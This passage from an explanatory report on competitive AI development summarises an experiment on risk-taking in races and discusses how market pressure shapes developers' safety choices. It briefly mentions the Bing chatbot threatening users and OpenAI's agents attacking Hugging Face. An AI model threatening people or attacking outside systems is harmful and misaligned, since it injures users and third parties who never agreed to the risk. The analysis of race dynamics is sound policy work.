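| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that each person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

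Neither happened. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions. When the maximum risk was only 10 percent, they chose it 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the first results, and more than two thirds of its players were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent version. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

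Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, despite a possible 90 percent risk of losing everything. If both always chose Unsafe for nine rounds, each would have 68 points before the risk of a setback and could expect to keep about 7, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. But the prize was large enough to make a small risk well worth taking. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would win 110.4 points with a 10 percent risk of losing them, for an expected 99. The rules therefore gave players a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally, but once both did so, neither was ahead.

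Because their predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In their most detailed analysis, the ratio was 1.8. In another, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined towards Unsafe from the start, it fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

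The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they trailed. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round behavior. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again if they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these results are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

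The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it can show how people behave in a race but not how much less safely they behave because of competition.

Companies could be more careful than these players or less. A company has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation, and it makes decisions over months, while the players were anonymous, risked a couple of pounds and could not talk to each other. But the players risked only their own money, whereas an AI accident can hurt people who had no part in the decision, which gives companies less reason to be careful.

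The companies' behaviour has some parallels with the experiment. The clause about careless rivals in OpenAI's safety policy resembles the imitation among participants. Google sped up its product reviews in early 2023, when it was behind, but it was behind again in the summer of 2026 and still didn't release Gemini 3.5 Pro. The experiment suggests that people in a race watch each other closely, which makes it more plausible that the companies reacted to each other, but explaining any particular decision would still require their own records.

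### When customers reward safety

Neither Gan's model nor the experiment includes customers who can leave after a bad experience. In most industries, the risk of losing customers to competitors with better products is an important reason to be careful. Trout (2025) makes this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which considers whether insurers could help regulate AI. He finds that for small risks, and for accidents involving a company's product, market forces add to the pressure from possible lawsuits. A monopolist would face less market pressure, since its customers would have nowhere else to go.

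The rivalry between OpenAI and Google sometimes gave companies a commercial reason to make their products safer or more reliable. Microsoft was trying to win users from Google when it quickly restricted its Bing chatbot after users reported threats. Bard's mistake about a telescope hurt Alphabet's share price and gave Google a good reason to check its next demonstration more carefully. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 as safer than earlier models, presumably because it thought customers would care. Businesses that let an AI agent work on their computers have especially strong reason to care whether it follows instructions.

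This works only if customers can recognise the safer product, and a buyer usually knows less about an AI model's risks than the company that made it. Users could see Bing's threats, but they had no way to know that OpenAI had squeezed the final tests of GPT-4o into one week. Competition may then encourage companies to fix only the faults that people notice.

Customers also have less influence when an accident harms someone else. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, ChatGPT still worked normally, so most of its users had no immediate reason to switch to a competitor. Trout, who works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, argues that the market does too little to discipline developers over catastrophic accidents that harm others, and that a race for market share distorts what they invest in. He adds that a disaster at one developer could damage the reputation of all of them,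 as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. A careful company would then share the blame for a careless competitor's accident, which makes being careful less profitable.
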